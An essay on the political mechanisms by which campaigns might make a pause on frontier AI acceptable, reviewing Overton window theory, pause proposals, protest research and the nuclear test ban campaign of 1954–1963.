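# Can public campaigns make a pause on frontier AI politically thinkable? Mechanisms and precedents

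## What the Overton window is and what a pause on AI would be

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without appearing too extreme to win or keep office. Joseph Overton developed the idea at a Michigan think tank in the 1990s, and journalists now use the term for almost any change in what people are willing to discuss. Since 2023 campaigners have asked for a pause on frontier AI, meaning a halt to the development of AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, for a set time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build with very large computing resources.

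By December 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly supported a slowdown, and a bill in the US Congress contained a pause, but no government had adopted either. The debate could have moved for reasons that had little to do with campaigners, and a debate can move a long way without any law changing. People who talk about "shifting the Overton window" usually treat three questions as one: whether the debate moved, whether campaigns moved it, and whether policy followed.

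### Overton's idea

Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, which promotes free markets and limited government. He wanted to explain what a think tank is for, given that politicians tend to avoid proposals that would lose them votes. Joseph Lehman (2009), a colleague who later became the center's president, described Overton's scheme, which orders all the possible policies on one subject by how much government control they involve. Overton drew the line vertically, with the least free policies at the bottom and the most free at the top, so that nobody would mistake it for the left–right spectrum. At any one time, only a group of neighbouring policies on the line is politically acceptable. This range can move up or down, and widen or narrow.

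The Mackinac Center illustrates this with schooling. At one end of the line, every child must attend a federally controlled school, and at the other, the government has no policy on school attendance. Virtually no American politician backs either. Tax-funded school districts, charter schools and regulated private schools lie in between, and politicians champion all of them. The center uses Prohibition as an example of the window moving over time, since it was once federal law and hardly any politician would endorse it now.

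In Overton's scheme, politicians rarely move the window themselves. They are, in the center's words, "more followers than they are leaders". Lehman says that society changes first, then politics, then policy, and he calls a politician who shifts the window alone "a rare and special case". Other politicians who back a policy outside the window can expect a hard re-election campaign. On this view, lobbying lawmakers for an unpopular policy is mostly wasted effort. According to Brown, Overton thought the think tank's job was to change which ideas people would entertain, and sympathetic politicians would then pick them up. Lehman has since allowed that events can also move the window, arguing in The Daily Wire that the COVID-19 pandemic pushed it sharply towards government control almost overnight.

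Overton died in 2003. According to The New Republic, he never wrote the idea down, and Lehman coined the term and trained other conservative think tanks to use it. In 2006 the commentator Joshua Treviño introduced it to more conservative readers and added the scale that many people now attribute to Overton: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. Mises Wire defines an unthinkable idea as one too radical for public discussion, and a radical idea as one that activists debate but the mainstream does not.

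Overton ordered policies by how much government control they involve, whereas Treviño's scale ranks them by how acceptable people find them. A compulsory halt to AI development sits near the government-control end of Overton's line whatever anyone thinks of it, but it can move up Treviño's scale as opinion changes. People who say that a pause has become "thinkable" are describing its position on Treviño's scale.

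In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Matthew Yglesias distinguishes two versions of the theory of how ideas gain acceptance. The original advice was to persuade the public that an unfamiliar idea is good. In the later version, activists make extreme demands so that lesser ones look moderate. He thinks the original advice is sensible, if a bit banal, and says there is no evidence for the later version.

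### Four things to observe instead

The main problem with the Overton window is that there is no agreed way to find its edges. Do Not Research's *Opening the Overton Window* calls it a "conceptual metaphor" and notes how little academic work exists on it. In a recent attempt to measure it, *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had more than two dozen language models write essays as extreme ideologues, plotted the resulting positions on a two-axis political map, and took the area covered as the size of each model's window. The areas ranged from under 1% of the map to 67%. They still list standard measures of the window's boundaries as future work, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of their method would be for a legislature.

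The New Republic raises the further difficulty that a polarised country may have separate windows for the Republican base and for Democrats, and no single window for the nation.

There is also something circular in the way people apply the concept. Suppose a senator endorses a policy that everyone thought was outside the window, and wins re-election. Either she is one of Lehman's rare leaders or the window had already moved and nobody noticed. If she loses, the policy was outside after all. Every result fits, so the theory has predicted nothing. This does not make the metaphor useless, but it does mean that "the window has shifted" is not a finding. Four other things can be observed more or less directly:

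- Public support is the share of people who say yes when a pollster describes the policy to them.
- Salience is how much the issue weighs with people when they vote or act. Pollsters get at it by asking which problems matter most, and turnout, donations and letters to legislators give some indication too.
- Endorsement is the number and rank of officeholders and other elites (executives, scientists, party leaders) who back the policy by name.
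- Adoption is a law, regulation or signed agreement that puts the policy into force.

A policy can have wide public support and still not be adopted. In a hypothetical country, 70% of voters favour a two-year halt on a pesticide, and one legislator's district has 100,000 voters divided in the same way. Of the 70,000 who favour the halt, 1% care enough to change their vote over it, which makes 700. Of the 30,000 who oppose it, many of them growers or people who work for growers, 5% do, which makes 1,500. Backing the halt would therefore lose her a net 800 votes. She and most of her colleagues stay quiet. A few members with safe seats sponsor a bill, but it never gets out of committee. Support is 70%, salience is about 2%, endorsement is slight and adoption is zero.

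The pesticide halt counts as popular on Treviño's scale, one step short of policy, but it is outside the Overton window by Overton's own test, which is whether a politician can back a measure without electoral harm. Reporting the four numbers avoids the argument over whether the halt is inside the window. The numbers need not rise in any fixed order. Elites sometimes endorse a measure before the public has heard of it, and governments adopt many measures that voters never think about.

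### Crediting a campaign

Even if all four measures rise after a campaign, the campaign may not have caused the rise. An accident or an alarming scientific report could have prompted both the marches and a government response that would have happened without them. Causation can also run the other way, because people join campaigns that seem likely to win.

The quantity one would like to know is the counterfactual effect:

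counterfactual effect = P(outcome with the campaign) − P(outcome without the campaign)

Here P is probability. The outcome needs a date, because a campaign may bring about a law some years earlier than it would have passed anyway. The effect can also be negative, if a campaign provokes enough hostility to block a policy that would otherwise have passed. Nobody can observe either term, because history happens only once, so both have to be estimated.

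Charlie Harrison tried this in 2023 for a set of past decisions to restrain a technology. He looked for technologies that had met with protest and that resembled AI both in the forces driving them (commercial profit, rivalry between states) and in the motives of the people who wanted to stop them. He counted public advocacy as protest, as well as demonstrations. He then read about each case for two to four hours and estimated, as a range, how much difference protest had made. A range of 5–15% in his list means that protest raised the probability of the outcome by 5 to 15 percentage points. His lowest range is 1–10 points and his highest is 40–70.

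Harrison's first version mistakenly calculated the effect of a protest by subtracting the event's probability without protest from 100%, because the event had occurred. He corrected the definition after a reader objected that an event which occurred need not have been certain. If a ban had a 30% chance of passing without protest and a 45% chance with it, and it passed, the effect of the protest was 15 percentage points, not the 70 that Harrison's original calculation would have given.

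When people say a campaign "won" something, they often mean that it wouldn't have happened without the campaign. We can use the same figures to calculate how likely that is. If the protest could only have helped, then given that the ban passed, the probability that it would have failed without the protest is 15 divided by 45, or one third. So a campaign with a modest effect in percentage points may still have a fair claim to a particular victory.

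Harrison's ranges are not strong evidence. They are one person's judgement after an afternoon with each case, and he said he might have overlooked important history. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. Nearly all his cases are technologies that somebody did restrain, so they cannot show how often protest fails. I think this would be a more serious weakness than the others if he had meant the cases as a sample, but he did not. The exercise is useful because it puts a number on the second term of the formula, the probability without the campaign, which campaigners' own histories tend to leave out.

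### What people mean by a pause

"Pause" also needs a definition, because the word covers several proposals that differ in what would stop and for how long. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) opened with "industry and government calls for a pause", although the industry's leaders had asked for a slowdown eleven days earlier. The models that count as "frontier" also change from year to year, so a legal halt would need a fixed threshold of capability or computing power.

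The simplest version of a pause is a halt to training for a fixed term. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a halt of "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no end date. Other proposals tie the halt to a trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that AI labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though agreeing to that is much easier than agreeing to stop now.

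A ban on superintelligence instead targets AI that exceeds human thinking across practically all fields. Such a ban can be conditional. Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement wanted a prohibition until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that combines a ban with a pause. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose a ban on superintelligence with no end date and a separate pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

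According to its sponsors' summary, the bill covers AI systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Press accounts describe it as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. The threshold in the summary is much lower than surpassing people at practically everything, and it might well include systems close to those already in laboratories. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

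A slowdown reduces the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for one on 12 September 2026 and added that "progress will still seem fast" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had complied, because there is no agreed speed to slow down from. To address this, a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to jointly negotiate a "pacing framework" that third parties could verify.

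A request for the means to slow down later is weaker still. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so it would be wrong to count the signatures as endorsements of a pause.

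A moratorium on data centres restricts construction rather than the training of AI models. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal moratorium that would last until national safeguards cover the safety of AI, the sharing of its economic gains with workers, and its effects on electricity prices and the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the measure as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. The announcement also reports that more than 100 local communities have adopted their own moratoriums. Including these would make a tally of "AI moratoriums" look impressive, but a developer turned away by one town can still build in the next county.

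Finally, a treaty would bind states and could include any of the other measures. It would address the most common objection to a national pause, which is that rivals would carry on. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but its domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry had objected to this.

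## How hearing a radical demand changes what people accept

A campaign for a halt to AI development could succeed without getting a halt, if the demand made a slowdown easier for politicians to back. That depends on how people react to a demand they consider extreme. Such a demand might make a weaker proposal look moderate, encourage people to voice a view they had kept to themselves, or give legislators something ready to adopt when a crisis arrives. It might also put people off. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied all these reactions, though mostly in debates about climate, race, taxes and animals.

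### Comparison

People judge how extreme a policy is partly by comparing it with other proposals. Suppose a voter places herself at 50 on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (total state control). She places one bill at 35 and a stricter one at 70, so she prefers the lighter bill, which is 15 points away from her rather than 20. Then somebody proposes a measure at 100, and by comparison the stricter bill seems to her to be at about 62. She now prefers it because it is only 12 points away, although neither her position nor the text of the bill has changed.

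Six survey experiments compared American respondents who saw only mainstream policies on an issue with others who also saw an extreme policy. Broadly, seeing the extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. There was no sign that respondents' own positions moved. Matthew Yglesias's claim that there is no evidence for this use of extreme demands is therefore too strong.

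It is less clear how much of the effect would remain in a real political argument. Opponents of a moderate bill can call it the first step towards the extreme one, which encourages voters to judge the two together. Extreme proposals also come from both sides. If activists demand a halt to AI and an industry group demands the repeal of every AI law, a slowdown may seem no more moderate than it did before.

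### Permission

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misstate their views because they expect disapproval. If many people do this at once, each underestimates how many others agree, and so has a reason to keep quiet.

Small differences in how much support people need to see before they speak up can have very large effects. Imagine ten legislators who all privately favour a measure. One will endorse it alone, another will do so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first endorsement brings in the second legislator, and soon all ten are on board. But if the legislator who needed one colleague needs two instead, nobody follows the first, and the measure appears to have only one supporter even though private opinion is the same. A campaign might therefore succeed by emboldening one person, or it might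 run for years with no visible effect, and it would be hard to predict which.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested the idea around the 2016 US presidential election and published the results in 2020 as *From Extreme to Mainstream*. They offered to send money to an anti-immigration organisation on participants' behalf. Before the election, participants were less willing to accept if somebody else might learn of their choice. This gap disappeared among participants who had been told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. Their private willingness to donate did not rise, so the news seems to have changed what they expected others to think of them.

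This mechanism works only if people already agree with the demand privately and see credible evidence that others do too. An election result is much better evidence than a march by a few hundred committed people. That evidence can also harden opposition. When a radical party first wins seats in a parliament, its sympathisers may conclude that their views are now respectable, while its opponents see a broken norm and move further away.

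### Timing

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three largely independent streams. An accident or an alarming statistic draws officials' attention to a problem. Specialists spend years working on proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. Elections and changes in the national mood happen on their own timetable. Major policy change becomes likely when the three streams meet, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. Unlike Overton's window, which is a range of acceptable policies, a policy window is a period of time and can close within weeks.

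On Kingdon's theory, a campaign for a seemingly hopeless policy may be useful preparation, because officials in a crisis tend to choose something they have already heard of. But the theory is much better at explaining laws after they pass than at predicting them, because anyone looking back at a new law can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment.

The 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, made gun violence vivid when proposals for gun control already existed. *Protest and State Policy Agendas* tracks gun bills and protest marches in all fifty states, month by month, from 2017 to 2019. Marches for gun control were associated with a higher chance that a state would advance and enact gun control bills, though they did not appear to discourage bills that loosened gun laws. But people may march more where legislators are already inclined to act, so this association could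 exist even if the marches had no effect.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest. It could help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. Historical cases are poor evidence of which effect is stronger, because activists sometimes turn to harsher tactics when a moderate group is already winning the public's attention. The radicals then seem to have caused a success that came before them.

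*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) gets around this with two online experiments in the United States. Participants read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment (1,116 people), the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood. In the climate experiment (1,656 people), the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year, and its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

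Radical tactics helped the moderate group a little. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when the other group used moderate ones. In the climate experiment the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 56th percentile. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more, and thought other people supported it more.

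Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand lowered that group's support by 1.9 points on the seven-point scale, about twice as much as radical tactics did. Campaigners who hold peaceful rallies for an AI pause combine a radical demand with moderate tactics. In the experiments, that combination clearly reduced support for the group using it, with no clear benefit to the moderate group.

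This result need not conflict with the six experiments on comparison, in which an extreme policy did help a moderate one, because those experiments measured support for policies, whereas Simpson and colleagues measured support for organisations. A voter may find a slowdown more acceptable after hearing about a halt without supporting any group that campaigns for a slowdown. Even the gain from radical tactics may be smaller outside the laboratory, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues point out favours a contrast. With more time in between, people might remember only that activists had thrown stones.

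Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample for Social Change Lab, a protest research group, just before and after the blockade, and 1,415 people answered both times. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support for Friends of the Earth also tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more.

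The survey had no control group, and the annual UN climate conference, COP27, opened the day before the blockade began. Social Change Lab replies that if the conference explained both the growing awareness of Just Stop Oil and the support for Friends of the Earth, awareness would also have been associated with support for climate policies, which it was not. This is reasonable, but other causes could still explain much of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with a gain of 0.09 points in support. If both figures are in the survey's original units, awareness accounts for a rise of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06 that the survey recorded.

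Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not increase support for climate policies. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but well within the range of chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation. As people heard more about the blockade, those who had felt close to Friends of the Earth from the start tended to become more favourable to climate policy, while others tended to become less favourable.

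Earlier work by two of the radical flank researchers gave activists good reasons to avoid extreme tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Blocking highways and vandalising property reduced support for movements that used these tactics, largely regardless of participants' ideology. In five of the six experiments, the tactics also reduced support for the movement's central cause. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, this happens because people stop identifying with a movement whose behaviour they find extreme. Activists face a dilemma because the same behaviour gets them noticed.

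Later experiments consistently find that disruption harms the group responsible, but most of their other findings differ. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested four protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The more extreme the protest, the more support fell, both for the group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Support for a moderate group did not increase. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports different results from two smaller experiments, one on university catering in the United Kingdom (485 people) and one on fracking in the United States (455 people). Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511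 people in the UK. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) ran a survey experiment on mass obstruction by climate activists.

| Research | Group using extreme tactics | Moderate group | The cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | Lost support | – | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lost support | Small gain | No change detected |
| Ostarek and colleagues | – | Small gain | No gain linked to the protest |
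| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lost support | No gain detected | Lost support |
| Dasch and colleagues | Lost support (US) | Gained support (UK) | – |
| Nylund and colleagues | Lost support | – | No loss detected |
| Joly and colleagues | Viewed negatively | – | No significant change |

The experiments may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Simpson and colleagues compared a group that threw stones with one that marched, while the French experiment compared participants who read about extreme protest with a control group. An experiment with a few hundred people can also easily miss a two- or three-point fall in support for a policy, so the French result deserves more weight than the smaller studies that detected no harm to the cause. None of the experiments in the table shows extreme tactics increasing support for a policy.

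Researchers also give activists conflicting advice. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates should stress how their tactics differ from the radicals'. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the messages they share, so that moderates can benefit from the attention radicals attract. A moderate group could perhaps do both, but it would have to endorse the radicals' complaint while condemning their tactics.

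### What rain can show about protest

Survey experiments only measure what people say shortly after reading a description. The ideal way to test whether protest changes votes would be to choose at random which towns have large protests. Simply comparing towns that had large protests with towns that didn't doesn't work, because a town with a big rally probably already leaned towards the protesters' side.

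Rain changes the size of outdoor rallies almost at random. Fewer people turn up when it rains, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. Wetter places may also vote differently from drier ones, so researchers have to compare places with the same usual chance of rain, some of which happened to get wet. If the places that stayed dry later vote differently from those that got wet, the size of the rally is a plausible reason. Economists call rain used in this way an instrumental variable.

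Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain of at least a tenth of an inch cut attendance by 0.082% of a county's population, about half the average of 0.16%. Each additional 0.1% of the population at a rally raised the Republican vote share by 1.9 percentage points at the 2010 midterm elections, eighteen months later. These figures imply that dry weather on the day of the rallies increased the Republican vote share by about 1.6 points.

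Sitting members of Congress whose districts had stayed dry also voted more conservatively afterwards, and Democratic members there were more likely to retire. The effect on members' votes did not fade. If rallies had mattered only by informing politicians about public opinion, it should have faded, because polls and later events would have revealed the same opinion in the rained-on districts. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and went on to form local groups, which recruited volunteers and raised money.

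These effects are very large. In a county of 100,000 people where 30,000 vote, 100 more protesters would mean 570 more Republican votes. That is possible if the protesters spent the next year and a half knocking on doors. But the method assumes that rain affected the vote only by changing how many people came to the rallies, which may not be true. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies involving weather and found 194 ways the assumption might fail, because weather affects so much else that people do. He calculated that fairly modest side effects would be enough to overturn many published results. Madestam and colleagues checked rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no cumulative effect as large as that of the rally day, so a general link between wet weather and voting is an unlikely explanation. A side effect specific to the day is harder to rule out. For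 instance, a sunny rally might be more enjoyable and make better television, whatever its size.

Researchers have also used rainfall to separate the effects of violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s. After the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the United States. Using rainfall that week to predict which counties were near the violence, they estimated that it lowered the Democratic candidate Hubert Humphrey's share of the November vote by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rainfall earlier in April, and later in the month when there were few protests, had no detectable relation to the vote. Direct comparisons between counties near and far from the violence give a much smaller loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Even a loss of about two points in the affected counties would have been enough to turn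 a Humphrey victory into a defeat in three quarters of simulations.

Nonviolent protest by Black Americans had the opposite effect. Mostly white counties within 100 miles of it moved about 1.6 points towards the Democrats compared with similar counties further away, although this estimate relies on matched counties, not rain. News coverage may explain the difference. Nonviolent campaigns put civil rights on front pages, and the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. Violent protest was followed by headlines about riots and growing concern about law and order. Both kinds of protest made race a more prominent issue, but voters alarmed by riots wanted something very different from what the protesters wanted.

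Peaceful protests did not always win support. The Poor People's Campaign, which King was planning when he died, held peaceful protests around the country in 1968. On average, these had no discernible effect on the next two congressional elections, but in the South, the Democratic vote and turnout fell where the protests took place.

### From attitudes to laws

The Tea Party and the civil rights movement are famous because they were unusually successful, so they probably make protest look more effective than it usually is. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied nearly every protest in the United States from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects including the environment, guns, immigration and gender equality. The protests produced a lot of online activity but very little change in opinion, votes or legislation. An earlier version, *Social Movements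 and Public Opinion in the United States*, described the effects on opinion and voting as precise zeros for every wave but one, meaning that the data were good enough to detect a moderate effect.

The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. They increased support for the Democratic Party and led to more legislative activity on racial issues. The shift in opinion was still uneven. *The opinion-mobilizing effect of social protest against police violence* reports that favourable views of the police fell quickly among liberal Americans and those with low racial prejudice. Some of these changes may have come from the killing itself, which millions of people watched on video. The protests began within days, so weekly polls cannot easily separate the two effects.

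*Do protests work?*, a review limited to the most rigorous studies, gives a 90% probability that protests work in certain contexts, but describes how far this generalises as unclear. That seems right, and most protests could still achieve almost nothing. Most of this research would also miss the slowest effects, which a poll taken two weeks after a blockade cannot detect. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder, 2018), for example, used surveys of more than 150,000 people and found evidence that the protests of the 1960s still influence attitudes.

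Extra support gives legislators little reason to act if it comes from people who will not vote on the issue, as in the hypothetical pesticide halt. Protest may do more where a majority already agrees, by showing legislators that some of that majority cares enough to turn out. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) argues that protest reliably changes policy only when a lasting organisation combines it with continued lobbying of legislators. The Tea Party is the best-measured example. Its local groups spent the eighteen months after the rallies recruiting volunteers and raising money, and had a midterm election in which to use both.

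## Turning a scientific warning into a halt: the campaign against nuclear tests

Between 1954 and 1963, scientists and peace campaigners asked three rival powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons. All three halted tests for almost three years from late 1958, without a treaty. In 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allows them underground.

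### How fallout became a political issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly twice what the testers expected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, reports that radioactive fallout covered some 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to life. It reached 236 people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One crew member died within months.

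India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium-90 in food. The body treats strontium-90 much like calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk build it into their bones and teeth.

In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that Stevenson wanted America to stop alone, without inspections, and Stevenson did little to correct him. Eisenhower won 58% of the vote, and most political reporters thought the proposal had hurt Stevenson. But Eisenhower was a popular war hero, and crises in Egypt and Hungary dominated the end of the campaign, so the result is weak evidence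 of what voters thought about halting tests. In 1958 Eisenhower halted American nuclear tests.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began collecting scientists' signatures against nuclear tests in 1957, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in over 40 countries. It asked for an international agreement to stop tests, which avoided the weakness in Stevenson's proposal. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) likewise called on all countries to suspend testing immediately, in the newspaper advertisement that introduced the group in November 1957. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped persuade Stevenson to take up the issue, wrote the text, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. In Britain, protest marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to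 Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis started asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. They eventually collected about 320,000. The first results, published in November 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950. The survey began after the moratorium of 1958, so it can only have helped with the treaty, though it is often credited with stopping the tests.

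### What the public would accept

Most Americans never favoured stopping nuclear tests unilaterally. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis based on more than 500 opinion surveys, shows that people treated a unilateral halt and an agreement with the Soviet Union as separate issues. In a March 1955 survey, 80% wanted American hydrogen bomb tests to continue and 15% wanted them to stop. Interviewers then asked the 80% about an agreement by all countries, including the Soviet Union, to stop testing, and 62% of them, or 50% of the whole sample, thought it a good idea. Together with the 15% who already wanted tests to stop, that makes 65% in favour of a mutual halt, 20 months before Stevenson lost the 1956 election.

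The table shows how answers varied with the question asked and the date of the poll. The last row comes from Harris (1963), *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, and the others come from Graham.

| Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Go ahead with the planned hydrogen bomb tests | 71% |
| March 1955 | Continue American tests | 80% |
| March 1955 | Stop, at least if all countries agree to | 65% |
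| April 1957 | Fallout from testing is a real danger | 52% |
| March 1960 (Minnesota) | Restarting American tests this year is a poor idea | 51% |
| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Approve of restarting, after the Soviet Union did | 89% |
| July 1963 | Favour a test ban agreement with the Soviet Union | 73% |

Campaigners taught people about fallout. The share of Americans who could say what it was rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961. Yet only 10 to 20% gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or support a ban (10% in Harris's poll). When Gallup asked in 1959 what the country's most important problem was, only 1% to 3% named nuclear testing.

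Graham concludes that the movement chose the wrong message and should have talked about a mutual agreement from the start. This may be too harsh, since SANE and Pauling did ask for a mutual agreement, and a frightening story about milk can get an issue into the newspapers even if people later give pollsters another reason for their view. But the polls undermine the popular account that fear of fallout turned the American public against testing.

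### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958 Washington saw less disadvantage in a halt than it had after Bravo. The United States had shown that it could test large devices underground, so it would have an alternative if it gave up atmospheric tests. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that by the end of the year the country would probably be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all classes of weapon. A halt would therefore protect an American lead. Days later the Soviet Union, which had just completed its largest series of tests so far, announced that it was stopping unilaterally.

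This put Eisenhower under pressure abroad. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked colleagues whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation" of the United States. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, starting when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries rushed through more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union set off two more in early November. None of the three tested another nuclear weapon until September 1961.

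The moratorium covered test explosions everywhere, including underground. It did not cover the design or production of weapons, and the American stockpile roughly tripled while it lasted, from about 7,000 warheads at the end of 1958 to about 22,000 at the end of 1961. It also did not bind France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960.

No inspectors checked compliance, so each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect radioactive particles in the air, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. In the summer of 1958, a conference of experts from both sides had designed a better system of 170 monitoring posts. They estimated that it would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The governments never built it because they could not agree on who would staff the posts, or who would decide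 when a suspicious tremor justified a visit.

New American data then suggested that small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation suspected a pretext, and it was right to challenge the figures, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford report that secrecy kept the mistake hidden for several years.

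The moratorium gradually lost its political and legal basis. Eisenhower extended it once, then declared at the end of 1959 that it had expired, but promised not to test without notice. After that, both sides refrained from testing by choice. The Pentagon, the American weapons laboratories and the Soviet military all wanted to resume. A summit in May 1960 that might have produced an agreement collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would test again.

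The Soviet Union carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in the next 60 days, a pace that suggests it had begun preparing well before the announcement. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric ones the following spring. The two countries conducted more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. They and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years to 1958, so the pause seems to have postponed many tests rather than prevented them. Negotiators had spent most of the three-year moratorium arguing about how to catch secret violations, yet it ended with a public announcement. Better detection would not have saved it, because neither side had promised to maintain it and neither faced a penalty for resuming tests.

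### A treaty limited to what both sides could check

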